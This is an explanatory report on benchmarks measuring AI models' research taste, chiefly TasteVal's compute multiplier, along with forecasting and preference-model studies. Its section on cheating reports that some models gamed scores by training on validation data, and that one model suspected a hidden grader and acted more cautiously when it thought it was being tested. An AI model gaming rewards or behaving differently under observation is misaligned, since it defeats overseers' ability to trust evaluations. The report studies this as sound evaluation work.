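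Comparing models by their Brier scores (lower is better) is misleading, because rare events are easier to forecast well. If a share p of results pass, a constant forecast of p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at a 20% pass rate and 0.25 at 50%. The table compares each agent with this constant forecast, calculated from that agent's pass rate.

| Model | Results that passed | Agent's Brier score | Always forecasting the pass rate | Agent's probabilities |
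|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 | Too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 | Too high |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 | Too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 | Too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 | Too low |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5.5 in the raw scores mostly disappears when both are compared with a simple forecast that gives every experiment the same probability. Astra beat that forecast by 25% and Opus 5.5 beat it by 20%, while GPT-6 Luna did worse. The simple forecast is based on the actual pass rate, which gives it an advantage, so beating it takes some skill at telling which experiments are more likely to pass.

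A low pass rate can reflect strict pass criteria rather than poor experiments. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the lower end of a confidence interval to clear the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the average to clear it. In one case, four proposals tested the same idea, and all four results supported it. The three that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed, but the one that had set it at 8 failed.

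The agents' preparation gave them little advantage as forecasters. Kanke asked a fresh copy of each model to forecast the same results after reading only the seed paper and the five proposals. The fresh copies' Brier score was 0.006 worse than the agents', a difference that could easily be due to chance. The proposals had to be detailed enough for another agent to carry out, so they may have contained most of what the proposing agent knew.

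When agents ranked their experiments, their top choice was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the first experiment the agent had written down worked about as well, because agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they had written them. Their top choices passed 47% of the time and their bottom choices 29%, so they seem to have favored experiments that were likely to succeed. That is questionable if the purpose of an experiment is to learn something, since one that is almost certain to succeed reveals little.

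The study included no human researchers, so it can't show whether people would choose better. The auditors also saw the results before judging an experiment's value, which probably favored experiments with clear outcomes. When Kanke planted errors in ten finished experiments to test the auditors, they caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals. The two models that checked novelty often disagreed.

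### Predicting scores in TasteVal

*TasteVal* mainly measures how efficiently a model uses experiments to improve a result, but Jaffe and Sherburn also used its records to test directly how well models predict results. They took 1,173 experiments, some proposed by people and others by models, from 120 runs on four tasks. Each experiment had a score, a description that made sense on its own, and at least two scored experiments before it. They gave a model the task, the new experiment, and the run's earlier experiments with their scores, and asked it to predict the new score.

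The tasks use different scales, so Jaffe and Sherburn divide each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.54 change by 0.06 and then 0.02, an average of 0.04. If a model predicts 0.58 for the next experiment and the result is 0.60, the scaled error is 0.02/0.04, or 0.5. They cap each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors don't dominate the average, then average within each task and across the four tasks.

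Two simple rules serve as baselines that require no understanding of the experiment. Predicting that the new score will equal the last one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting that it will equal the best score so far gives 0.561. In the example, the errors would be 1.5 and 1, respectively.

Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. To estimate this noise floor, Jaffe and Sherburn repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random starts. They calculated that someone who knew the true average result of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211.

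The best models have an error near 0.41, which closes about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the gap is measured from the better of the two simple rules instead of from 0.608, they have closed about 43% of it. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve that starts at 0.608 and levels off at 0.211. On that curve, models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

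That date is less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval accounts for the choice of runs but not for uncertainty about the choice of the four tasks or the shape of the curve. The noise floor is also a lower bound, because it leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description. Closing 90% of the gap means reaching an error of about 0.25, which no model could do if implementation differences raise the true floor by 0.04.

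Prediction error fell slowly, while *TasteVal* reports that compute efficiency doubled every three months on the same task suite. The two measures have different scales, and prediction error has a floor, so it can't improve exponentially for long. Still, the models' ability to predict scores did not improve as sharply as their efficiency. Choosing experiments well also depends on proposing good ones and learning from the results, and models may have improved more at those.

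### Letting predictions decide what to run

Predictions are useful in practice if acting on them leads to better research. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that improves machine-learning programs step by step. At each step, the agent wrote 15 modified versions of its best program so far. A preference model compared the versions two at a time in a knockout tournament, and only the winner ran in full. In the comparison condition, the agent picked one version at random.

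Foster and colleagues used 20 tasks, with ten attempts per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each attempt. Scores are on a scale where 0 is the worst result by any agent and 1 is the best published result. The open model Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the versions, so the gains did not come from a stronger judge.

Random selection reached an average of 0.684 after 24 hours. A preference model that read only the code and earlier results raised this to 0.711 and reached the random agent's final score after 14.9 hours, a 1.6x speedup. Another version also ran five-minute pilot experiments before choosing. It started more slowly because the pilots used part of the 24 hours, but it finished at 0.729 and reached the random agent's final score after 15.5 hours.

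These time savings are large compared with the gains in score because progress is slow late in a run. The score of the agent with the first kind of preference model rose only from 0.684 to 0.711 in its last nine hours. In a random comparison on the same task, an agent with either preference model beat the unguided one only about 59% of the time, and the lower end of the 95% interval was barely above 50%.

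In separate tests on past runs, three leading models picked the more promising of two programs 65% to 67% of the time by reading alone. With five minutes of pilot experiments, GPT-5 reached 78.5%. Extending the pilots to four hours raised this only to 84%, so Foster and colleagues kept them short. Five minutes of pilots therefore made a bigger difference to accuracy than the choice of leading model. The method may work less well for large training runs, where a five-minute pilot covers a much smaller fraction of the work.

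Foster and colleagues also estimated how much perfect selection could improve the score. They ran all 15 versions at every step, kept the one with the best validation score and counted only the winner's running time. This reached 0.748, so the preference model with pilot experiments had captured about 70% of the possible gain over random selection. Most of the remaining gap to the best published results came from the quality of the candidates, which better selection could not improve.

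## How does the TasteVal benchmark test the choice of experiments?

In *TasteVal*, the model or person being tested (the Researcher) proposes experiments and interprets their results. A fixed AI agent (the Coder) writes and runs the code. Because every Researcher works with the same Coder, differences in the final scores should mostly reflect how well each Researcher chose experiments and learned from them.

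Running the experiments also avoids relying on opinions of untested ideas, which can be misleading. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared reviewers' scores for the same ideas before and after execution. AI-written ideas scored higher than human experts' ideas at first, but their scores fell much more and ended slightly lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why earlier tests could not separate ideas from code

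*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent had 24 hours to train a model and submit predictions, which were scored only by where they would have placed on the human leaderboard. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, earned a medal in 16.9% of attempts. Another 17% of its attempts ended without a valid submission and so earned nothing, however good the ideas behind them were.

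The supporting software also made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with a program designed for Kaggle, which kept prompting it to improve its solution until time ran out. With a general-purpose program that often stopped early, it won medals in only 0.8%. Because the same model made the decisions in both cases, the gap reflects the software more than the model's taste. Later agents mostly stopped submitting invalid files, and the one in *The FM Agent* (2025) submitted a valid file almost every time. But a valid file can still come from a good idea that was coded badly.

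RE-Bench, another test from 2024, compares agents with people on seven hand-made research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn count both tests among the end-to-end benchmarks they criticize.

One possible solution is to grade each stage of the work separately. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 461 tasks from 51 published papers, each with a research question, an outline of the method and incomplete code. A judge model compared each agent's design, code and conclusion with the originals, and a separate check tested whether the code ran. The best agent met 18% of the design criteria and 20% of the implementation criteria, but it got everything right, with working code, on only 0.5% of the tasks that could be checked.

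Grading the design and the conclusion separately still doesn't isolate taste. The design grade rewards agreement with the original paper, so an agent that finds a better experiment loses points. The conclusion grade depends on whether the agent's code worked, and Kon and colleagues found that some agents wrote plausible answers without running the experiment.

Newer end-to-end tests have the same problem. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) removed the main method from five award-winning papers and asked agents to come up with their own. An agent using GPT-5 beat the older methods supplied with the task in only 1 of 15 attempts. The causes listed in the paper include overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which is poor taste, and trouble coordinating parallel jobs and running out of working memory, which are closer to implementation. The effect of each cause can't be determined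 from the final score.

### An example task

Jaffe and Sherburn, who both worked on *MLE-bench*, keep the eight tasks in their own benchmark secret, but they published the instructions for a similar task that they did not use.

The Researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The text includes news articles and encyclopedia entries, but also spam, cookie notices and machine-translated pages. The training program is fixed except for some settings, such as how fast the model learns. The Researcher may delete lines or words, repeat documents, choose their order and use existing models to rate them. It may not translate text or use another model to write more.

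The score measures how well the trained model predicts clean text that it has not seen. In a language with N tokens of such text, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that always gives it 2% has a loss of 3.9. The final score is the plain average of the nine losses. Zulu therefore counts as much as Mandarin, although the pool contains only 12 million tokens of Zulu and 1.47 billion of Mandarin.

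Suppose the Researcher gives each language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens. German has 1.21 billion tokens, so the Researcher can discard all but the best 5% and still fill the share. To fill the share in Zulu, each document has to appear between four and five times if the Researcher keeps everything, and about nine times if the Researcher discards the worst half.

A model learns less from the ninth reading of a page than from the first, but it also learns little from low-quality text such as cookie notices. The Researcher could instead shrink Zulu's share to 24 million tokens, repeat each page only twice, and give the other 31 million to languages with plenty of fresh text. The best option depends on how quickly repetition stops helping and how bad the worst Zulu pages are. The Researcher can test both with experiments, but they use up the compute budget. Rating every document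 with a large model might produce a better filter, but it would leave less GPU time for training runs.

### From proposal to result

In the published example, the Researcher's first experiment uses no filter. Each language gets an equal share, documents stay in pool order, the Zulu and Basque documents repeat until their shares are full, and every training setting stays at its default. The Researcher asks for the loss in each language and the number of repeats. The score will probably be mediocre, but it gives later experiments a baseline.

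An AI monitor reads the description before the Coder does. It rejects descriptions that leave research decisions to the Coder, contain code or other low-level programming details, dictate where files should go, or would reveal test data. If the Researcher wrote only "remove the bad Zulu pages," the Coder would have to decide which pages were bad, and the result would partly reflect the Coder's taste. If the Researcher supplied finished code, the result would partly reflect its programming skill. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in descriptions of research ideas, offers some support for the rule against leaving decisions to the Coder, since filling a gap could make the resulting code more faithful to the idea.

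A rejection uses no GPU time, and the Researcher can revise and resubmit the description. The monitor made the same decision as Jaffe and Sherburn on each of 30 descriptions from preliminary runs. With so few cases, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

The Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the program and runs it on one Nvidia H100 GPU. If an important detail is missing, it must mark the experiment as failed and explain what it needs rather than guess. It may repeat a run that it carried out incorrectly, but it may not try its own variations. The Researcher never sees the code, but it can watch the training curves, cancel the experiment, or ask about the Coder's progress. Another copy of Opus 4.8, the Liaison, reads the Coder's log and answers these questions.

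When the run ends, the Coder scores the trained model on the validation and test sets and writes a report. Software removes the test score from what the Researcher receives. A second monitor checks the report for leaked test results and for interpretation or advice. In the example task, the Coder may report that the loss was highest in Zulu, but may not suggest using less repetition in the next experiment. If the monitor finds a problem, the Coder must rewrite the report. This monitor reads only the main text, so it could miss a test result in a chart or attached file.

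The Researcher reads the report and decides what to do next. If Zulu did badly, the Researcher might halve the number of repeats, or test a filter on German first, where discarding text does little harm. The cycle continues until the run has used 40 GPU hours or 120 hours of ordinary time. GPU time counts only while the chip is busy, so a Researcher can think for a long time without losing compute. The 120-hour limit had very little effect on slow thinkers, since only 1.3% of model runs and none of the expert runs reached it.

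Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, and the best experts proposed about 49. These counts are not directly comparable because one experiment can include several training runs. Fable 5.1, another leading model, often bundled runs this way, whereas experts usually changed one thing at a time.

At any point, the Researcher can mark one submission as official, and its test score becomes the run's score. If it marks none, the submission with the best validation score counts. Because luck can inflate the best validation score, a careful Researcher might prefer a slightly lower-scoring submission that it has more reason to trust.

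### What makes a suitable task

Jaffe and Sherburn require every task to meet six criteria.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Uncontaminated | No solution exists online, and copying a solution to a similar problem does not score well |
| Saturation-resistant | The best possible score lies far beyond what experts achieve |
| Realistic | The task represents work done in frontier AI research |
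| Continuous | Scores vary by degree instead of being pass or fail |
| Non-trivial expert scores | An expert can do far better than the naive baseline, a deliberately weak solution, within 40 GPU hours |
| Diverse | The tasks together cover many areas of AI research |

The example task illustrates the second and fourth criteria. A slightly better choice of text lowers the loss slightly, so it gets a slightly better score. The loss can't reach zero, because nobody can predict every next word, but it can fall well below what an expert would reach in 40 hours. A model that overtakes the experts can still improve its score.

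The eight real tasks involve text and images. They include selecting training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Each task needs only one H100 GPU, so their subjects are more realistic than their scale.

Jaffe and Sherburn spent an average of 30 hours designing and building each task. They compared the written plan with the criteria, then checked trial runs by AI agents for errors, rule-breaking and scores too close to the maximum. Finally, a person tried to cheat the scoring and then to solve the task properly. Jaffe and Sherburn revised or dropped tasks that failed any of these checks, and did not change a task after the experts had attempted it.

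### The human experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had already done research on the subjects of their tasks. Their recent employers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant literature and wrote a short review. At that stage they knew only the general subject of their task, so they could not study its details in advance.

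Experts worked with the same Coder, monitors and budgets as the models. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the benchmark compares unaided human judgement with that of the models. However, the baseline does not measure how well researchers perform with an AI assistant, which many now have.

At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, so a model that matches the baseline has matched an unusually good attempt by a specialist. With 24 experts and eight tasks, there were three attempts per task on average. If three equally good experts differ only by chance, and their scores follow a normal distribution, the best will be about 0.85 standard deviations above their average. The expert baseline benefits from this selection, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times per task and averaged the results.

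But two or three people are a small sample. If all of a task's experts happened to start with a poor idea, the baseline would be too low, and every model would look better on that task.

### Whether the split holds models back

Researchers who write their own code can notice problems that a report leaves out, such as a filter that deletes far more text than they intended. Separating the roles could therefore make a model look worse at research than it is. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with six attempts at each and the same budgets.

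TasteVal measures efficiency with the compute multiplier. The expert baseline is 1x, and a higher multiplier means that a model needs less computing time to reach the same score. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84x with the split and 0.80x without it, a ratio of 1.05 (95% interval 0.69 to 1.67). There is no sign that the split hurts, but the interval is wide enough that the split could have cut the model's efficiency by almost a third or raised it by two thirds.

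The single agent and the split system also reached their similar totals in different ways. Alone, Opus 4.8 completed about three times as many training runs as the split system but scored its work only half as often. It was slightly more likely to pursue improvements in the validation score that were due to chance. Splitting the system raised the cost of model use from $101 to $190 per run.

This check may also have used the model that the split hurts least. As the Researcher, Opus 4.8 wrote instructions for another copy of Opus 4.8, which may understand them unusually well. Working through the Coder might hurt a model from another company, or a person, more, but this experiment can't show whether it does.

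### Cheating and awareness of the test

Models sometimes raise their scores in ways that the task doesn't permit, a problem known as reward hacking. In the example task, a model could train on the validation text, which would inflate its validation score. After each run ended, an AI agent based on Opus 5.5 audited it with access to all the logs. Jaffe and Sherburn checked each submission that the agent flagged and discarded those that broke the rules. If a run's official submission was discarded, the valid submission with the best validation score replaced it. A run with no valid submissions received the score of the naive baseline.

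The auditor flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. The flag rate was 8% for o3 and GPT-5.4 and 10% for Kimi K2.5. Training on the validation set was the most common violation, accounting for a third of invalid submissions. Checking flagged submissions by hand catches false accusations, but not cheating that the auditor missed. The auditor also judged runs by the same model it was based on, and it could share that model's blind spots about what counts as cheating.

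A low rate of cheating is less reassuring if models behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for signs of this in 16 runs by Fable 5.1 and 16 by GPT-6 Astra, using Fable 5.1 for most of the reading. In about half of its own runs, Fable mentioned a "grader" or "verifier" beyond the known scoring program. It usually then followed the stricter reading of an unclear rule. In one run, it gave up a modest gain to avoid possible disqualification. The review found no such remarks by GPT-6 Astra.

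This caution probably lowers Fable's score slightly, if it affects it at all, so it does not suggest that the benchmark exaggerates the model's taste. But it makes the low cheating rate weaker evidence of how models would behave in ordinary research. The search was also small and could find only suspicions that a model stated.

### Choices that could favor one side

The experts had far more descriptions rejected than the leading models did. The table shows averages per run, and the expert figures come from the best attempt on each task.

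| Researcher | Experiments proposed | Descriptions rejected | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best experts | 48.8 | 5.6 | 12% |
| Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.6 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.7 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 4% |

Three quarters of the experts' rejected descriptions left out too much detail, and another 10% were unfinished and submitted by accident. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten, so the experts seem to have learned what the monitor required. Jaffe and Sherburn do not see the rejections as clear evidence that the setup held the experts back, because a rejection uses no GPU time.

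That is right about the direct disadvantage, especially since no expert ran out of time, but there may also be an indirect one. People who are tired of rewriting descriptions may choose experiments that are easier to explain, and experts who are still learning how to instruct the Coder may get less out of their first experiments. Models have no trouble writing long, exact instructions. The experts also asked the Liaison a median of 28 questions per run, compared with 4 in the model runs that used it, which suggests that the experts found it harder to work without seeing the code. The benchmark may therefore partly measure skill at directing an AI programmer rather than skill at choosing experiments.

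Because the Coder, both monitors and the Liaison are all Claude models, the benchmark could also favor Claude models over their competitors. The rejection rates show little sign of this, since the monitor rejected GPT-6 Astra's descriptions about as rarely as those of Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about as often as those of Opus 4.7. But these rates don't measure how faithfully the Coder implements the descriptions that pass, and a Claude Coder might be more faithful to another Claude model's descriptions because the two models use words in similar ways. The Coder isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model, though the writing style may be a strong clue. The most direct test would be to repeat some of the runs with a Coder from another company.

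Jaffe and Sherburn wrote all the tasks, so their ideas about good research affect every score. They watched AI agents attempt the tasks before finalizing them. Rejecting tasks on which agents scored too close to the maximum would make the benchmark harder for models, while keeping only problems that suit short, well-defined experiments might make it easier. The forecasters Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, whose model of AI progress depends on research taste, helped with the design. None of this is evidence of bias, but tasks written by researchers with no stake in the forecasts would be a useful check.

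Such a check is difficult because the tasks are private. Privacy prevents models from memorizing published solutions. *MLE-bench* used public competitions with solutions available online, so Chan and colleagues had to compare agents' code with those solutions to detect copying. But outsiders can't inspect the eight private tasks for flaws, repeat the runs or recruit stronger experts. They can build their own tasks from the published example and the description of the method, but if the results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original result was wrong or the new tasks required different skills. Giving the original tasks to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement would avoid that problem while keeping the tasks out of training data.

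## What does it mean that a model is 2.3 times as compute-efficient as an expert?

The best result on *TasteVal* is a compute multiplier of 2.30x, by Claude Opus 5.5. The experts had 40 GPU hours for each task, so the figure means that Opus 5.5 would need only about 17 to match their final scores. The multiplier quantifies the idea in *TastyBench* that better research taste works like extra computing power. On a scale that compares the final results themselves, Opus 5.5 finished 14% ahead, so the multiplier does not mean that its results were 2.3 times as good.

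### Comparing two runs

For each run, Jaffe and Sherburn plot the test score of the selected submission against the GPU hours used so far. To compare a model with an expert, they take the lower of the two final scores, s, which is the highest score that both sides reached. The compute multiplier is

M = Tₑ(s) / Tₘ(s)

where Tₑ(s) and Tₘ(s) are the GPU hours that the expert and the model needed to reach s. The calculation charges the weaker run for its whole budget, and the stronger run only for the hours until it first reached s.

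The table gives invented scores for an expert and two models. Zero is the naive baseline, and 1 is the expert's final score.

| GPU hours used | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.50 |

Model A finishes ahead of the expert, so the comparison uses the expert's final score of 1.00. The expert is counted as using 40 hours to reach that score, and Model A took 20, so Model A's multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. Model B finishes behind the expert, so the comparison uses Model B's final score of 0.50. Model B is counted as using 40 hours, and the expert took 10, so Model B's multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25x. OpenAI's o1, a real model from 2024, also finished behind the experts. Its multiplier of 0.07x means the experts needed an estimated 7% of its budget, just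 under three GPU hours, to match its final score.

A multiplier of 2x does not always mean that the expert took twice as long to reach the same score, because the calculation counts all 40 hours for the weaker run. Suppose the expert in the table had reached 1.00 at hour 25 and then made no more progress. Model A would still get 2x, although it reached the same score only five hours earlier. Runs often stall like this. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their selected submission after hour 30, and even for the much newer Fable 5.1 only 43% did. The rule is still defensible, because the weaker side had those hours and gained nothing from them.

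### Averaging over runs and tasks

Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of a model's results, first over its six runs on each task and then over the eight tasks. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product.

The geometric mean suits ratios. If a model gets 4x on one task and 0.25x on another, it needed a quarter of the expert's time on the first and four times the expert's time on the second, so neither is ahead overall. The geometric mean is √(4 × 0.25), or 1x. The ordinary average is 2.125x whether we compare the model with the expert or the expert with the model, so each would appear about twice as efficient as the other.

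A single extreme task can still change the result a lot. If a model's multipliers on three tasks are 1x, 2x and 4x, the geometric mean is the cube root of 8, or 2x. If the third were 32x instead, the mean would be the cube root of 64, or 4x. The model's overall efficiency would appear to double, even though it was no better on the other two tasks.

A model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between *TasteVal* tasks. With eight tasks, making one multiplier 100 times smaller divides the overall figure by the eighth root of 100, or about 1.8. That alone would lower Opus 5.5's figure from 2.30x to about 1.3x.

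To estimate the uncertainty, Jaffe and Sherburn draw eight tasks at random from their eight, allowing repeats, then draw runs within each task the same way and recalculate the multiplier, repeating the process 1,000 times. Any given task is missing from about a third of the draws, so a result that depends on one or two tasks varies widely. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval runs from 1.15x to 4.37x, which means the model might need anywhere from 9 to 35 hours of GPU time to match what the experts achieve with 40.

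### Linking weak and strong models

Comparing models with experts alone works only for models near the experts' level. Suppose two models both reach the expert's final score after 20 hours, then one stops improving while the other goes on to score 1.5. Both get 2x, because the method measures only how quickly they reached the expert's score. The method also can't distinguish between weak models. If the expert's first submission came after one hour and scored 0.30, a model that finishes at 0.25 and one that finishes at 0.05 both get 1/40, or 0.025x, because the expert has no earlier submission to compare them with.

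Jaffe and Sherburn therefore use three references: GPT-4, the human experts, and Claude Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date. They assign the experts the release date of Opus 4.8, whose multiplier of 0.84x is close to the experts' own.

Each reference combines several runs by taking, for each score, the fewest GPU hours that any of them needed to reach it. On a single task, the expert reference may therefore follow one person who started quickly and another who finished well, which makes it harder for a weaker model to match than any one expert's run.

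Models that can be measured against two neighboring references link the scales of those references. A model qualifies if its overall multiplier against each is between 0.05x and 3x. Suppose one such model gets 1.2x against the experts and 0.6x against the Opus 5.0 reference on one task. The Opus 5.0 reference then appears to be 1.2/0.6, or twice, as efficient as the experts on that task. If a second linking model gives a ratio of 3, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √6, or about 2.45. A newer model that gets 0.9x against the Opus 5.0 reference on this task would then get 0.9 × 2.45, or about 2.2x, relative to the experts.

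Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5.0, so its 2.30x comes from this kind of conversion rather than from a direct comparison with the experts. The 17 hours is therefore an equivalent, not a recorded time.

The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score, although each linking model measures it only at its own final score. The ratio varies up to ninefold between tasks, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimate it separately for each one. Their intervals include the uncertainty in these estimates, but not any error from assuming a constant ratio across scores.

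Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the result depends on the 40-hour limit by recalculating every multiplier as if the runs had ended sooner. With any limit of 10 hours or more, Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0x and 2.4x, and Fable 5.1 stayed between 1.6x and 2.0x.

They considered and rejected an ability scale like those used in school testing. Such a scale can rank models of very different strengths, but its units are not amounts of compute, so forecasters could not use the results directly.

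### More efficient, but only slightly better

The performance multiplier ignores how quickly a run progressed and compares only where it ended:

P = (S − S₀) / (Sₑ − S₀)

where S is the model's final test score, S₀ is the score of the naive baseline and Sₑ is the score of the expert baseline. The formula also works on tasks where lower scores are better. If the naive baseline has a loss of 5.0, the expert reaches 4.0 and the model reaches 3.86, the performance multiplier is (3.86 − 5.0)/(4.0 − 5.0), or 1.14.

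The table shows both measures for selected models, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last column shows whether the compute multiplier's interval lies entirely above or entirely below 1x.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier | Efficiency compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30x (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) | Higher |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72x (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) | Unclear |
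| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) | Unclear |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29x (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) | Unclear |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84x (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59x (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) | Lower |
| o1 | 0.07x (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) | Lower |
| GPT-4 | 0.03x (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) | Lower |

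Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1x. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably also beat the experts, but the data don't rule out that they are somewhat less efficient.

The models' intervals overlap a great deal, but the overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about their order because all the models faced the same eight tasks. A draw that includes more of the tasks on which models do well tends to raise all the multipliers together. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore have more confidence in the overall trend than in any single model's figure.

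Opus 5.5 can be 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts but only 14% better because scores rise slowly late in a run. 2.3 times the compute is about 1.2 doublings (2^1.2 ≈ 2.3). If each doubling beyond the experts' 40 hours added about 0.12 to the score, 1.2 doublings would add 0.14, which is Opus 5.5's lead. The preference models that Foster and colleagues tested also saved a lot of time but raised scores only a little.

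The more useful measure depends on the decision. A laboratory with more ideas than GPUs benefits if each project needs half the time, even if the results are no better. Someone who needs the best possible model at the end of a fixed project would gain little by replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5.

A model can also be less compute-efficient than the experts but match or beat their final scores on average. Opus 4.8 is slightly less efficient than the experts, but its final results are on average about as good. Suppose a model's compute multiplier is 1.5x on one task, where its final score is 1.4, and 0.4x on another, where its final score is 0.75. Its overall multiplier is √(1.5 × 0.4), or 0.77x, but its average final score is above 1. On a task where scores level off early, a small shortfall in score can correspond to a large difference in hours.

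### Which experts, and how many GPUs?

Since the expert baseline is the best attempt on each task, Opus 5.5's advantage over a typical expert in the group is probably larger than 2.30x. Its advantage over the world's best researchers could be smaller, or they could be ahead of it.

The 95% interval does not account for luck in recruiting the experts. Jaffe and Sherburn compute it by resampling the tasks and the models' runs, but they keep the expert reference for each task fixed. If they had recruited experts who were 15% more efficient on every task, the lower end of the interval would have fallen from 1.15x to 1x. A difference that large is plausible with two or three experts per task, particularly since the experts' results varied widely. The evidence that Opus 5.5 beat these experts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it would beat another group recruited the same way.

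More GPU time might not have helped the experts catch up. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the scores of several models and the experts over the whole budget and found no clear sign that the experts would have overtaken the models in a longer run.

The saving is also in serial compute, so a 2x multiplier means the work takes half as long on the same GPUs, rather than needing only half as many GPUs to finish in the same time.

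For example, a team with 100 GPUs can start 100 small experiments at once, but it has to choose all of them before seeing any results. This would reduce the advantage of a model that is good at learning from each result before choosing the next experiment, and might help one that is good at proposing many different ideas at once. *TasteVal* did not test either situation.

### The model's own thinking

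Running a model to choose what to try also takes GPUs, but those belong to the companies that provide the models, and the compute multiplier doesn't include them.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its compute multiplier was 0.58x at low effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at maximum. The performance multiplier rose less, from 0.92 to 1.07 and then 1.11. Opus 5.0 was about 2.2 times as compute-efficient at maximum effort as at low effort, a larger difference than the one between Opus 5.0 and Opus 5.5 when both use maximum effort. The 2.30x figure therefore applies to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and the model's multiplier could be much lower at lower effort.

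Another version of Opus 5.0 had to do even more thinking. Normally a model can pause while an experiment runs, but this version had to keep working until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks in this comparison, it was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, and each run cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

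The extra tokens changed how the model worked. It often predicted an experiment's result as a number before seeing it, listed conditions for stopping a run, and searched the literature much more widely. Careful researchers do the same, which makes a real gain more plausible.

Thinking is a good substitute for experiments if a laboratory is short of GPUs for training runs and can buy model use from someone else. But a company that develops its own models may use the same chips for thinking and experiments. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $282 per run. Of that, $100 paid for 40 hours of GPU time at $2.50 an hour, and the other $182 paid for model use by the Researcher, the Coder, the Liaison and the monitors.

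At the same hourly price, $182 would pay for another 73 GPU hours, almost twice the budget that the benchmark counts. Companies' prices also cover other costs and profit, so this figure doesn't measure the computing power the models actually used. The experts' runs also used the Coder and the other assistants, so replacing the expert adds only the Researcher's share of the cost. Still, a company with one shared pool of chips would save less computing power than the 2.30x suggests.

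### Counting money instead of GPU hours

An average expert run cost $9,123, about 32 times as much as a run by Opus 5.5. Most of that was salary, which Jaffe and Sherburn set at $119 an hour. The experts worked a median of 67 hours, which comes to almost $8,000.

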